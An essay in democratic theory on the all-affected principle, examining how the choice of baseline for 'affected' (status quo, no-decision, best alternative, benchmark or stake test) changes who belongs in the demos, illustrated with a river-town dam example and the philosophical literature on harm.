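# Affected compared with what? The baseline for judging whether a decision affects someone

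## What does it mean to say that a decision affects someone?

The all-affected principle, also called the all-affected interests principle, is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Before a democracy can vote on anything, it has to settle who belongs in the demos, the group of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Political theorists proposed the principle as an answer to this question. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, called the question "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers" in 1970. Frederick Whelan gave it its usual name, the boundary problem, in a 1983 article. The boundary is any limit between the people who have a say and the people who do not, whether or not it is a line on a map.

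Standard definitions of democracy tend not to specify who gets to vote. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, for example, defined the democratic method as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for the people's vote. Arrhenius points out in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (2018) that this definition leaves open whose votes they compete for.

Some real disputes are about whom a decision affects, and so who should vote on it. When the Good Friday Agreement went to a referendum, people voted in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the citizens of Great Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those electorates a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats. The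 same problem arises on a smaller scale. When Stockholm held a local referendum on charging drivers a congestion fee, only city residents could vote, although many people from the suburbs drove in regularly.

A vote on who should vote would not settle such disputes, because somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that "democratic theory cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries, and Dahl came to much the same view.

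### The all-affected principle and its main rival

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea behind the principle to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's code of law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The modern wording is usually credited to Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should be entitled to take part in governing.

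Much of the all-affected principle's appeal comes from cases where deciding by territory who gets a vote leaves out people who should have one. Arrhenius imagines that the United States government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and has two possible sites. At one, in Nevada, the fallout would reach only US citizens. At the other, near the border, the wind would carry it only onto Mexicans. The government holds a referendum of US citizens, who choose the border site by a large majority. If the demos is the citizens of the state, nothing undemocratic has happened. Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, just across the water from Copenhagen, was a similar real case. Sweden's parliament controlled where the plant was built, and the Danes had hardly any influence over the decision, though they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

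Such cases support the principle but don't establish it, because other principles can condemn them too, as Miller (2020) notes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*. The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people a decision binds. Binding people can mean coercing them or, on a second reading that Valentini (2024) distinguishes in *Who Should Decide?*, issuing them authoritative commands. Miller thinks the all-subjected principle is the better guide to who should vote, because people who must live under enforced rules need some protection against domination by those who make them.

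Dahl thought the all-affected principle was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but it had consequences he found awkward. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because those elections affected their own countries so much. Dahl also saw that every decision affects a different set of people, so the principle seems to require a new electorate each time.

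Arrhenius replies to that last complaint by separating an ideal from a method for making decisions. Nobody could draw up a new electoral roll for every question, but an ideal does not have to work as an everyday procedure. People can use it to rank the available procedures, much as a utilitarian who cannot calculate the welfare effects of each act can still judge rules of thumb by how much welfare they produce.

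The regress arises from Whelan's assumption that people would have to vote on who is affected. Arrhenius replies that no such vote is needed, because who is affected depends on which effects matter, which is a question for theory, and on what each course of action would do to people, which is a question of fact. This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on the word "affected".

 If "affected" has no settled meaning, whoever picks the meaning also picks the demos, and the old difficulty comes back.

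### Compared with what?

Suppose one of the suburban drivers who had no vote in Stockholm is a nurse who drives to a hospital in the city centre every weekday. If the voters approve the charge, she has to pay for a trip that was free the month before, so the vote has affected her. If they reject it, she drives in the next morning without paying, through the usual traffic.

This time the vote has not affected her compared with the month before, since her week is the same. But it has affected her compared with the week she would have had under the charge, because she keeps the money and sits in traffic that the charge might have reduced. Both judgments are correct and rest on the same facts about the nurse and the ballot, but they compare her week with different situations.

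So whether a decision affected someone depends on a baseline, the situation with which the result is compared. The sentence "the vote affected the nurse" mentions only a decision and a person, so it is not definitely true or false until someone supplies a baseline. In ordinary talk people do this without noticing, and they usually supply the same one, which is why "affected" seems to need only a decision and a person.

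Philosophers who write about harm have run into the same gap, because on many accounts to harm people is to make them worse off, and "worse off" also needs a comparison. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) defends the view that someone suffers harm when things go worse for her than they otherwise would have. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a causal account with a historical baseline, namely how the person was doing earlier. The parallel with democratic inclusion is useful but not exact. A theory of harm has to explain a kind of injury, whereas the all-affected principle has to explain a claim to take part, and a person might have such a claim over a decision that would only benefit her.

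The general form is short. Person i is affected by choice x, relative to baseline b, if

|v(i, x) − v(i, b)| ≥ t

Here v(i, x) is how well placed person i is if the decision-maker chooses x, and v(i, b) is how well placed i is in the baseline situation. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. The threshold t is the smallest difference that matters. It has to be greater than zero, because otherwise a difference of zero would pass the test and every choice would affect everyone. If the nurse is at 50 on some scale of well-being in the baseline situation and the charge puts her at 44, she is affected when t is 5 but not when t is 10.

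Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, holds that only negative effects can create a right to participate. On that view, the test loses its absolute value bars and becomes v(i, b) − v(i, x) ≥ t, which excludes people who would only gain. The test still needs the baseline, because a loss is measured against one.

### The other gaps

The baseline is not the only thing that the bare principle leaves unsettled, and critics have mostly aimed at the rest.

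One gap is the choice of scale v, which determines which interests count. Some people are so disgusted by what their neighbours read or do in bed that their well-being suffers, but few would conclude that they should have a say in it. Theorists call these nosy preferences, and a usable scale has to leave them out. Arrhenius considers borrowing a scale from theories of justice, such as John Rawls's primary goods (roughly, the things a person needs whatever their plans) or Amartya Sen's capabilities (what a person is able to do and be). He doubts that either would fit unchanged, because the effects that entitle a person to a say may differ from the goods that a just state should distribute.

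A definition of "affected" must also specify how large and how likely an effect has to be. Lagerspetz requires that a decision be likely to affect a person's interests "in a significant way". Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably, or only possibly affect those interests. Counting possible effects helped lead the political theorist Robert Goodin to conclude that virtually everyone should vote on virtually everything. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a middle course, which counts the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take.

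Another question is how much say people should have in a decision that affects them. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that a say need not be a vote. The woman can hold a veto while the suitors keep the right to plead their case and send poems, which she is free to ignore. This seems right as a reply to Nozick, but it depends on a broad meaning of "say".

 

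Even where votes are the right instrument, some might count for more than others. Angell and Huseby describe three people who vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and only slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted in proportion to what each voter stands to gain or lose, all three pass, and each person gets their way on the proposal that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby see this as a reason to weight votes because they base the principle on personal autonomy. Anyone who thinks democracy requires equal votes will disagree.

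Perry (2024) argues in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* that many objections to the principle arise because critics combine a weak test for being affected with a strong form of influence, such as full voting rights, and the result looks absurd. Perry would instead give people different kinds of influence depending on how a decision-making structure affects them. Fung and Gray point out that the principle also leaves open which decision-makers it covers. Dahl wrote about governments, but other theorists extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals.

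A theorist could settle all of this and still not know whether the rejected congestion charge affected the nurse without specifying the baseline, b. To isolate the baseline's effect, we can hold everything else constant by assuming one agreed scale of well-being, one threshold, outcomes known in advance, and an equal say for everyone who counts as affected. Any change in who is included then comes from the baseline alone, and changing it can bring quite different people into the same vote.

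### The candidate baselines

Theorists can fill in b in four main ways:

- The status quo baseline is how things stood just before the decision.
- The no-decision baseline is how things would have gone if nobody had taken the decision.
- The best-alternative baseline is the outcome of the best option that the decision-maker did not choose.
- A neutral benchmark is a fixed standard, such as a fair share or a decent minimum, that does not depend on what was or would have been.

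Arrhenius's own definition of being affected belongs to a family that this report calls the stake test. Under this test, a person is affected if their well-being would differ across the options open to the decision-maker (the option set), whichever one the decision-maker chooses. The definition doesn't need a single point of comparison.

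## How much does the baseline change who is included?

In this example, a town sits on a river that floods more often every decade. The town can do nothing, build a dam upstream, or build a flood barrier along the waterfront. A national grant would pay for either project, so nobody's taxes depend on the choice. Six residents represent the population. The numbers measure, out of 10, how good each resident's situation is now and would be in ten years under each option.

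| | Now | Nothing | Dam | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleo | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Dov | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fay | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Eve | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 52 | 41 | 39 | 43 |

Ana farms the valley that the dam's reservoir would cover. Ben's house stands on the low bank, and the floods will ruin it unless the town builds something. Cleo runs a café on the waterfront, which the barrier would wall off from the river. Dov is poor and will stay poor whatever the town does. Fay fishes for a living, and the fish are dying out for reasons unrelated to the town's plans. Eve lives comfortably on the hill.

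Everyone knows these numbers in advance. The numbers are whole and any difference counts as an effect, so the threshold t is 1. The neutral benchmark is 8, and the best alternative is the unchosen option with the highest total.

### If the town builds the dam

On the status quo baseline, the dam affects Ana, who falls from 10 to 2, and Fay, who falls from 10 to 5. Everyone else ends up where they started. Fay counts even though the dam has nothing to do with the fish. Ben's house is still dry only because of the dam, but he does not count because he stays at 10.

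The no-decision baseline reverses both results. Fay is excluded because she would have dropped to 5 anyway. Ben is included because he would have dropped to 4, and Ana is still included because her farm would have survived.

The best-alternative baseline compares the dam with the barrier, which has the highest total. Ben is again excluded, since the barrier would have protected him just as well. Cleo is now included, because the dam leaves her at 10 and the barrier would have left her at 6. Her life is the same as it was ten years ago and as it would have been if the town had done nothing, so she counts only because of the comparison with a barrier that was never built.

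For the benchmark, the formula changes slightly and counts only people below 8, because a decent minimum is something people can fall short of. If distance in either direction counted, every option would affect all six residents, since none of them ends up at exactly 8. The people below 8 are Ana at 2, Dov at 3 and Fay at 5. This is the first baseline that includes Dov, even though no option would change his level.

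The stake test compares the three options with each other and does not use the "now" column. Ana could end up at 2 or 10, Ben at 4 or 10, and Cleo at 6 or 10, so all three are affected. Dov, Fay and Eve would each be in the same position under every option.

Ana is therefore on all five lists and Eve is on none. Whether the other four have a claim to a say depends on the baseline, even though nobody disputes the facts about the dam.

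Some people are on these lists because they gain. If only losses count, as Lagerspetz holds, Ben drops off the no-decision list and Cleo drops off the best-alternative list, which leaves Ana alone on both. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* rejects the losses-only view and argues that the reasons behind the principle must settle whether gains count. The dispute doesn't change who passes the stake test, because anyone whose position varies across the options would do worse under one than under another, and so has something to lose.

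### If the town chooses differently

The same comparisons for all three choices give these lists.

| The town chooses | Status quo | No decision | Best alternative | Below 8 | Stake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Ana, Fay | Ana, Ben | Ana, Cleo | Ana, Dov, Fay | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Barrier | Cleo, Fay | Ben, Cleo | Ben, Cleo | Cleo, Dov, Fay | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Nothing | Ben, Fay | nobody | Ben, Cleo | Ben, Dov, Fay | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

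If the town builds the barrier, the best alternative is to do nothing, which has a total of 41 against the dam's 39. The no-decision and best-alternative baselines are then the same, so they give the same list of affected people. If the town does nothing, the no-decision baseline is the same as the actual outcome. The difference is zero for everyone, so nobody counts as affected, including Ben, whose house floods.

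In the first four columns, the list changes from row to row. This is decision-dependence: who counts as affected varies with what the town decides. Only the stake test gives the same list in every row. The reason is visible in the definitions. The chosen option x is one of the two things that the baseline formula compares, so a different choice can produce a different list. (The benchmark version has x in it too.) Under the stake test, the affected are

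S = {i : max v(i, y) − min v(i, y) ≥ t}

where the maximum and minimum run over every option y that is open to the town. The option that the town actually chooses does not appear.

### Why the order matters

Goodin objected in 2007 that the all-affected principle is incoherent if "affected" means affected by the decision actually taken. The principle is supposed to settle who decides, but on this reading the answer depends on the decision itself, so nobody can know who should have decided until the decision is made.

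Miller raised the same problem with an example of two groups. The first must choose between a policy that would harm the second and one that would leave it alone, so whether the second group belongs in the vote depends on the result.

In the river town, the best-alternative baseline creates a problem that more information would not solve. If people vote for whatever leaves them best off, the people affected by each option would choose a different one. The dam affects Ana and Cleo. Ana objects only to the dam and Cleo only to the barrier, so together they would choose to do nothing. But doing nothing affects Ben and Cleo, who would build the dam because it would put them both at 10. The barrier also affects Ben and Cleo, so they would choose the dam over that too.

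On the no-decision baseline, the dam affects Ana and Ben, who would vote for the barrier, and the barrier affects Ben and Cleo, who would vote for the dam. Doing nothing affects nobody, so nobody gets a vote. On the status quo baseline and the benchmark, each choice gives a vote to exactly one person who cares which option the town picks, and it hurts that person. The resulting demos would therefore have voted against whatever the town chose.

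This happens partly because the numbers give every option exactly one opponent. If a project brought only gains, the people it affected might well have chosen it, and the circularity would do no harm. Even then, someone drawing up the electoral roll would first have to guess how the vote would turn out.

### Two ways to fix the list in advance

Arrhenius replies to Miller that the circularity comes from measuring effects against the status quo, which defenders of the principle need not do. If the harmful policy would leave the second group at −10 and the harmless one would leave it at 0, the group has 10 units at stake before anyone votes, whichever policy wins. On this view, who is affected depends on the options people face, not on which one they choose.

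In the river town, this means the demos is Ana, Ben and Cleo. With one vote each they are deadlocked, because each opposes a different option. Arrhenius would let people's influence vary with what they have at stake, which is 8 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 4 for Cleo. If each casts that weight against the option they dislike, the barrier meets the least opposition and the town builds it.

According to Lagerspetz, Goodin's solution is to count everyone the decision could possibly affect. Miller warns in his chapter in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), that this reading rapidly increases the number of decision-making bodies a person is entitled to take part in.

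Counting possible effects means including everyone named anywhere in a column of the table. The no-decision and best-alternative columns each include Ana, Ben and Cleo, the same people as the stake test. They match because, when any difference counts, at least one option must leave someone whose position varies across the options in a different position than "nothing" would, and the same is true of the barrier. The status quo column adds Fay to those three, and the benchmark column adds both Fay and Dov.

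So a theorist can keep a baseline without making the demos depend on the result. The baseline still matters, because it determines whether Fay gets a vote on a choice that cannot help or harm her.

### Changing the options

The stake test's list can change when the options change. Suppose a new national law requires every river town to build some kind of flood defence, so the town can no longer do nothing. Ben would be at 10 with either the dam or the barrier, so he no longer has a stake, and only Ana and Cleo are left to decide. The best-alternative baseline now gives the same pair whichever project the town picks, because each project has only one alternative.

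Ben does not seem to have a complaint here. He lost his vote, but the only option he feared was also removed. The national decision was the one that mattered to him, and under the stake test he had a claim to a say in it.

Dov's case would be more troubling. Suppose the grant could also pay for a clinic that would lift him from 3 to 4. With the clinic among the options, Dov has a stake and joins the demos. If the council removes the clinic before the vote, he loses both his say and the only option that would have helped him. Under the stake test he is then unaffected, which is true of the options that remain. Fung and Gray note that agendas and resources always make some options more available than others, and that several theorists therefore want the principle to cover that background as well as explicit decisions.

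Adding options enlarges the demos, which is how Goodin's electorate becomes nearly universal. As Lagerspetz puts the argument, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could go to another, so everyone in the world has a potential interest in how anyone spends it. If a grant that could build a clinic in the town could also build one on another continent, the patients there have a stake in the decision about the river.

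Arrhenius resists that conclusion by counting only the people with something at stake in the choice at hand, not those who would have had a stake in some other choice. That helps only if there is a fact about which choice is at hand. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "actually affected" reading against what he calls Goodin's "incoherence argument", and then has to address how to specify the choice set.

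One answer is Hultin Rosenberg's, which counts only options within a state's legal authority and capacity. Applied to the town, this limit would rule out the clinic abroad if the council may not spend money there, and doing nothing once the national law is in force. Whether it ruled out Dov's clinic would depend on the terms of the grant, so the officials who wrote those terms would have determined whether he gets a say.

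## Is a person affected if the decision changes how things stood before?

On the status quo baseline, a person counts as affected if her position after the decision differs from her position just before it by at least the threshold. This fits the ordinary idea of a decision changing something. When villagers say that a bypass changed the village, they mean that the high street used to be noisy and is now quiet. They don't need to know how it would have sounded under a different scheme.

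Comparing a person's situation before and after a decision is practical because both can be observed. Ana's farm was in the valley on the day of the vote, and the reservoir covered it after the town built the dam. A surveyor could show her loss with two photographs. To show that the dam protected Ben from floods, the surveyor would need a hydrologist's estimate of the floods that would have reached his home without it, and opponents of the dam could dispute that estimate for years.

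This advantage shrinks if the purpose is to decide who gets a vote, because the town needs its electoral roll before it has a dam. At that point, the later position has to be forecast whichever baseline is used. The status quo baseline still requires only that one forecast, because the earlier position already exists.

Even that half depends on the date chosen. Suppose the town publishes its dam plans a year before the vote, buyers lose interest in valley land, and Ana has dropped from 10 to 6 by the day before the vote. Measured from that day, she loses 4 instead of 8, and with a threshold of 5 she no longer counts as affected. A council could shrink its electorate by leaking its plans early. The later date in the comparison causes trouble too. A week after the vote, nobody's position has changed because construction hasn't started. Ten years after it, any change reflects both the dam and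 everything else that has happened since.

### Change, and change because of the decision

Lagerspetz describes a stricter version of the idea, which he takes from the political scientist Ludvig Beckman. If "affected" has a purely causal meaning, a decision affects only people whose actual situation (for example, the set of opportunities open to them) changes because of it. The plain before-and-after comparison requires only that a person's position has changed. Fay's position changes because the fish are dying, not because of the decision, so the causal reading excludes her.

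According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Beckman's 2008 article *Democratic Inclusion, Law, and Causes* compares this reading with a legal one, on which the affected are the people whom political decisions bind. Beckman finds many advantages in the legal reading and does not recommend the other. That puts Beckman close to the all-subjected principle.

Lagerspetz rejects the causal reading as well. He considers a choice between accepting a project and doing nothing, where one option would change only A's situation and the other only B's. On the causal reading, only A is entitled to take part if the first option wins, and only B if the second does. He finds it more plausible that the decision affects both people's interests, whichever option wins.

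Lagerspetz also says that on the standard approaches a non-event, such as a failure to decide, cannot be a link in a causal chain. If so, doing nothing cannot change anyone's situation, so it cannot affect anyone. This makes the example odd, because it needs someone like Ben, whose position will get worse unless the town acts, and it needs that decline to count as an effect of not acting. The plain comparison does count it, since Ben goes from 10 to 4 when the town does nothing. The strict causal reading means Fay no longer counts as affected, but it also excludes Ben in the only row of the river-town table where the status quo baseline had included him.

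### Miller's circle

In the 2009 passage that Arrhenius quotes, Miller takes "affected interests" in "its simplest sense", where people are affected if the policies a demos adopts make them significantly better or worse off. Miller objected that nobody can tell whether the second of two groups belongs in the vote until the vote is over. In Arrhenius's numerical version of the case, policy 1 gives group X 10 and group Y −10, while policy 2 gives X 5 and Y 0.

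On the status quo baseline, the answer depends on where the two groups start, which these numbers leave out. The table compares four starting points.

| X and Y start at | Policy 1 affects | Policy 2 affects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | X and Y | X |
| 5 and 0 | X and Y | nobody |
| 0 and −10 | X | X and Y |
| 10 and −10 | nobody | X and Y |

Miller's description, in which one policy harms Y and the other has no impact on it, fits the first two rows. In the last two, Y already lives with something as bad as policy 1, perhaps smoke from a factory that X owns. Policy 1 then changes nothing for Y, so Y has no claim to a say if X chooses it. The last row is the most uncomfortable because policy 1 there means keeping the factory as it is, which affects nobody, and Y counts as affected only if X decides to clean the factory up.

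The circularity causes trouble when including people would change the outcome, which is also when inclusion matters most to them. In the first row, suppose that the numbers are each member's position and that everyone votes for whatever suits them best. X on its own would choose policy 1, but policy 1 affects Y, so Y should have voted too. If Y has more members than X, the two groups together choose policy 2, which affects only X, so only X should have voted. No electorate then consists of exactly the people affected by the policy it chooses. If X has more members, policy 1 wins with or without Y, and the right electorate is both groups.

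Arrhenius replied that defenders of the principle need not measure effects against the status quo. On the stake test, X has 5 at stake and Y has 10 in every row.

The reply works, but it slightly misidentifies the source of the problem. Suppose we compare each policy with what would have happened without a decision, instead of with the status quo. If both groups would have stayed at 0, the first row is the same as before, including the circle. Arrhenius's test avoids the circle because it compares the options with one another, regardless of which one the voters chose.

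Goodin's remedy of counting everyone whom any option could affect also works with the status quo baseline, and in all four rows it gives both X and Y. The result can still differ from Arrhenius's test when the threshold is high. Suppose a person is at 5 now and would be at 2 under one policy and 8 under another. The two policies differ by 6 for her, but each changes her current level by only 3. With a threshold of 5, she counts as affected on Arrhenius's test but not on the status quo baseline.

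It is also unclear how firmly Miller held the view that Arrhenius attacks. In 2009, Miller wrote that the circle follows if we take the phrase in its simplest sense. Arrhenius does quote him as assuming a comparison with "the status quo ante", the earlier state of affairs, which sounds more committed. But in a 2020 endnote, Miller left the matter open, asking whether being affected means that the decision actually taken changes your material position, or that your position might change depending on what the group decides. He calls this a "vexed question", sets it aside for reasons of space, and refers readers to Arrhenius's reply among other discussions. Miller doesn't need to answer it, because he rejects the all-affected principle as a general solution. The exchange is therefore better read as a warning to defenders of the principle than as a dispute between two definitions.

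### Fay and Ben

Solving the circle does not fix the list of people, because the baseline still picks out some of the wrong ones.

Fay gets a say in the choice between a dam and a barrier, though neither can bring back her fish. Likewise, if the town's biggest employer closed, every worker who lost a job would count as affected by whatever the council decided that year, including the colour of the park benches. The size of the electorate would depend on the local economy instead of on the council's agenda.

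Goodin has argued, roughly, that it is harmless to give a vote to someone like Fay, who has no reason to use it. Lagerspetz illustrates the argument with a decision that affects a thousand voters but not another million. If people vote only on their interests, the million have no basis for choosing and vote at random, about 500,000 each way. Their votes cancel out, so the thousand still decide.

Lagerspetz answers that real people vote out of trivial or mistaken interests, nosy preferences and old prejudices, so the million could overrule the thousand for any of these reasons. I think Lagerspetz has the stronger argument, and the river town shows that the problem can arise in small groups too. When Ana, Ben and Cleo are deadlocked, a fourth vote cast on a whim is enough to defeat any option it opposes.

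Ben is the opposite case, because under this baseline he is unaffected when the dam saves his house. The same happens with prevention in general. When a vaccination campaign works, the people it protects are as healthy as before, so the more completely it works, the fewer people it affects under this baseline.

If everyone whose position would change under any option gets a vote, Ben gets one, because doing nothing would take him down to 4. But a council often asks only whom a particular proposal would affect. Suppose the river town held a hearing on the dam and invited everyone whose position under the dam would differ from their present one. It would invite Ana, who loses her farm, and Fay, whose position would change in the same way without the dam. It would not invite Ben, whose house the dam saves. If the town invited only people whose position changes because of the dam, it would exclude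 Fay, but it would still leave out Ben, because his position doesn't change.

### Is the existing distribution a neutral starting point?

A different objection is that measuring effects against how things stand unfairly treats the present distribution as the natural default, so that changing it requires the consent of those who would lose, while keeping it requires no one's consent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this charge in a 1987 article on American constitutional law, *Lochner's Legacy*. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905) the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and the case gave its name to a period in which the Court overturned many laws protecting workers. As Bernstein (2003) summarises the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the justices' main error was to believe that the market, as the common law (the body of judge-made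 rules on property and contract) had shaped it, was part of nature, and to use it as the baseline for judging what the state did. The more usual criticism is that the judges were too active. With that market as the baseline, a law that raised wages looked like the state taking from employers, while the rules that had produced the low wage did not look like state action at all.

Historians of the Court may not accept this as an account of what the justices were thinking. Bernstein disputes it, and Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, granted that the earlier article "was not a work of legal history". The philosophical point still holds, because it is about what a baseline can hide, regardless of which judges it misled.

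Suppose a democracy is deciding whether to build a clinic that would raise Dov from 3 to 4, funded by a tax that would lower Eve from 9 to 8. On the status quo baseline, passing the tax affects both of them and rejecting it affects neither. If only losses count, as Lagerspetz holds, passing it affects only Eve. Even if we then count everyone whom some option would make worse off than now, only Eve has a claim to a say. Dov has none, because the worst outcome for him is staying at 3.

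If gains also count, and we look at every option, Dov and Eve both get a say. So the status quo baseline is most conservative when combined with the view that only losses matter, and much of the charge of bias applies to that combination. Some of the charge still applies to the baseline itself, because once the council has turned the clinic down, by that baseline the refusal did not affect Dov.

A defender could reply that the Lochner comparison is overdrawn. The justices used their baseline to decide which laws were permissible, whereas this one only decides who takes part, and participants remain free to redistribute whatever they like. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help Dov if Eve votes on the clinic without him.

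The more substantial reply is that people build their lives around what they have, which gives present holdings some weight even if the distribution is unfair. Eskridge (2023), in *Reliance Interests in Statutory and Constitutional Interpretation*, describes how people and companies rely on public law when they plan their activities, and how society relies on legal entitlements when it adapts to new technology and economic conditions. Eskridge is writing about how courts should read legal texts, not answering Sunstein, but his point also applies here. Ana may have planted orchards that take fifteen years to become profitable and turned down work elsewhere. A stranger who would have gained 8 from some other project has the same amount at stake, but has not arranged a life around it.

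This supports giving extra weight to people like Ana. It gives weaker support to the status quo baseline itself, because people rely on the future they expect, which can differ from the present. If Fay has known for years that the fish are dying, she has had time to plan for a fall to 5, though on the status quo baseline she loses 5. If everyone knows that a farm subsidy is due to end next spring, farmers cannot reasonably plan on keeping it, though it is part of their present income. Ben may have bought a house on the low bank because he expected the town to keep the river out, as it always had. The status quo baseline leaves out these expectations because it records only how things stood the day before the vote.

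## Is a person affected if things would have gone differently without the decision?

The no-decision baseline avoids both of the status quo baseline's mistakes about the dam. It compares the town's future with the dam to its future without the dam, so Ben counts as affected and Fay does not.

The view in ethics most similar to this baseline is the counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Klocksiem defends. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the usual formal version, which says that an event harms a person overall if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one without the event that otherwise differs least from the actual world.

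*Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) retells a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross that shows the appeal of comparing what happened with what would have happened without the decision. A terminally ill patient is suffering more each week. A doctor gives the best treatment, which also hurts, though less than the illness would have. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, so a before-and-after comparison implies that the doctor harmed the patient. Compared with what would have happened without it, the treatment was a benefit, which is what almost everyone would say.

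### When someone else would have built the dam

Suppose the national grant will pay for only one project on the river, and if our town does not use it, a neighbouring town will claim it to build the same dam in the same valley. Then the dam would be built even without our town's decision.

| | Without our town's decision | Our dam | Our barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 10 |
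| Cleo | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Our dam affects nobody. The reservoir covers Ana's farm, but a reservoir would have covered it anyway, and Dov, Fay and Eve are at the same level in every column. The barrier affects Ana, who gains 8, and Cleo, who loses 4. Ana therefore counts as affected if the town spares her farm but as unaffected if the town floods it.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts before another that was about to do the same thing or something worse. In an example from Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015), Jim breaks someone's arm. If he had not, Joe would have torn it off at that moment. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account Jim did not harm him. Rabenberg thinks this refutes the account.

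In Norcross's example, a basketball coach chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Without the anger management classes he has taken, he would have done something much worse to her. Eggleston notes that, by this baseline, the nastier a person is, the more of their cruelty counts as kindness, because they would otherwise have done worse. A council could similarly excuse a bad road by pointing to a much worse one it had nearly approved.

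In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman rules out that excuse by arguing that you harm someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. If the coach had done nothing, the philosopher would have gone home unhurt, and if the council had done nothing, there would have been no road.

This does not help Ana, since the neighbours flood her if our town does nothing. Immerman accepts the parallel result for two rival gangsters who both have orders to kill a politician. If the first kills him, knowing that the second would have, the first has arguably not harmed him. The argument for this verdict relies on a comparison with a rescue. If I dislocate a pedestrian's shoulder while pulling her out of the path of a drunk driver, nobody thinks I harmed her overall, because we count what the driver would have done. It is then hard to justify ignoring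 what the second gangster would have done.

The argument is reasonable about harm, but whether someone has a claim to a say is a separate question. While the barrier is available, Ana has an obvious reason to want a vote, and she gets one if the roll includes everyone whom any option would affect. The case is harder when the barrier is unavailable and our town can only build the dam or leave it to the neighbours to build. Ana is then at 2 whatever our town does, so she fails the stake test as well. She has no claim on the neighbours either if our town would build the dam when they didn't, so whichever town floods the valley can say that the other would have done it anyway.

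One response is to assess the towns together. Derek Parfit suggested that several acts can together harm a person even if none does so alone, and Neil Feit later defended this idea. The harmful group is the smallest group of acts for which the person would have been better off if none of them had occurred. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that this compares what happened with the wrong alternative, and that such groups don't make anyone worse off. For example, if the two towns in Ana's case had not both been set on a dam, one of them might still have been.

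That may be a good objection to calling the pair of plans harmful. It matters less for democratic inclusion, where the question can be what the towns could do together instead of what they probably would do. They could leave the valley alone, which puts Ana at 10, or flood it, which puts her at 2. Someone would still have to bring the two councils together to make a joint decision, but Ana has a claim to a say in that decision even if she has none in either town's separate vote.

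### Hanser, Bradley and Norcross

Other philosophers answered preemption by giving up the simple comparison, in ways that would produce quite different electorates.

Matthew Hanser proposed in *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) that suffering harm is a kind of event. As Rabenberg explains the view, the basic harm is losing some quantity of a basic good, such as sight or intelligence. Further harms build on it, the first being prevented from gaining such a good. The man with the broken arm has lost the use of it, regardless of what Joe was about to do.

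If we count a home and a livelihood as basic goods, Ana's loss is real even if someone else would otherwise have caused it, and she has a claim against the town that actually floods her. Fay has suffered a loss too, but the town did not cause it. Our dam seems to benefit Ben by preventing a loss, but the neighbours' dam would have stopped the flood anyway, so it is unclear whether ours prevents it.

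Rabenberg objects to Hanser with the case of a dying patient whose left little finger is paralysed. One pill would leave her paraplegic but able to move the finger without effort. The other would cure her completely, except that moving the finger would always hurt slightly. She asks for the second pill and gets it. Hanser's account implies that she has suffered a harm, because the pill prevents her from gaining a perfect finger, and Rabenberg finds this plainly wrong. The objection has little force against a theory of who gets a say, because it makes sense to say that she should help choose the pill even if it is odd to say that the cure harmed her.

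Ben Bradley drew a more drastic conclusion in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). According to de Villiers-Botha's *Harm* (2017), Bradley thought the counterfactual account was the most plausible one available but still fatally flawed, partly because of preemption. He recommended that moral theory stop relying on the notion of harm. A democrat who took the same view of "affected" would drop the word and list the grounds for having a say directly, such as losing your home or having to pay for the project. Ana would qualify for losing her home, whatever would have happened without the decision.

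A list needs its own justification, which is a drawback because the all-affected principle was attractive for seeming to give one answer to the question of who belongs. There is also less reason to go this far here. Bradley wanted a notion that could support a moral restriction on harming people, and "affected" can meet a lower standard and still support a right to be consulted.

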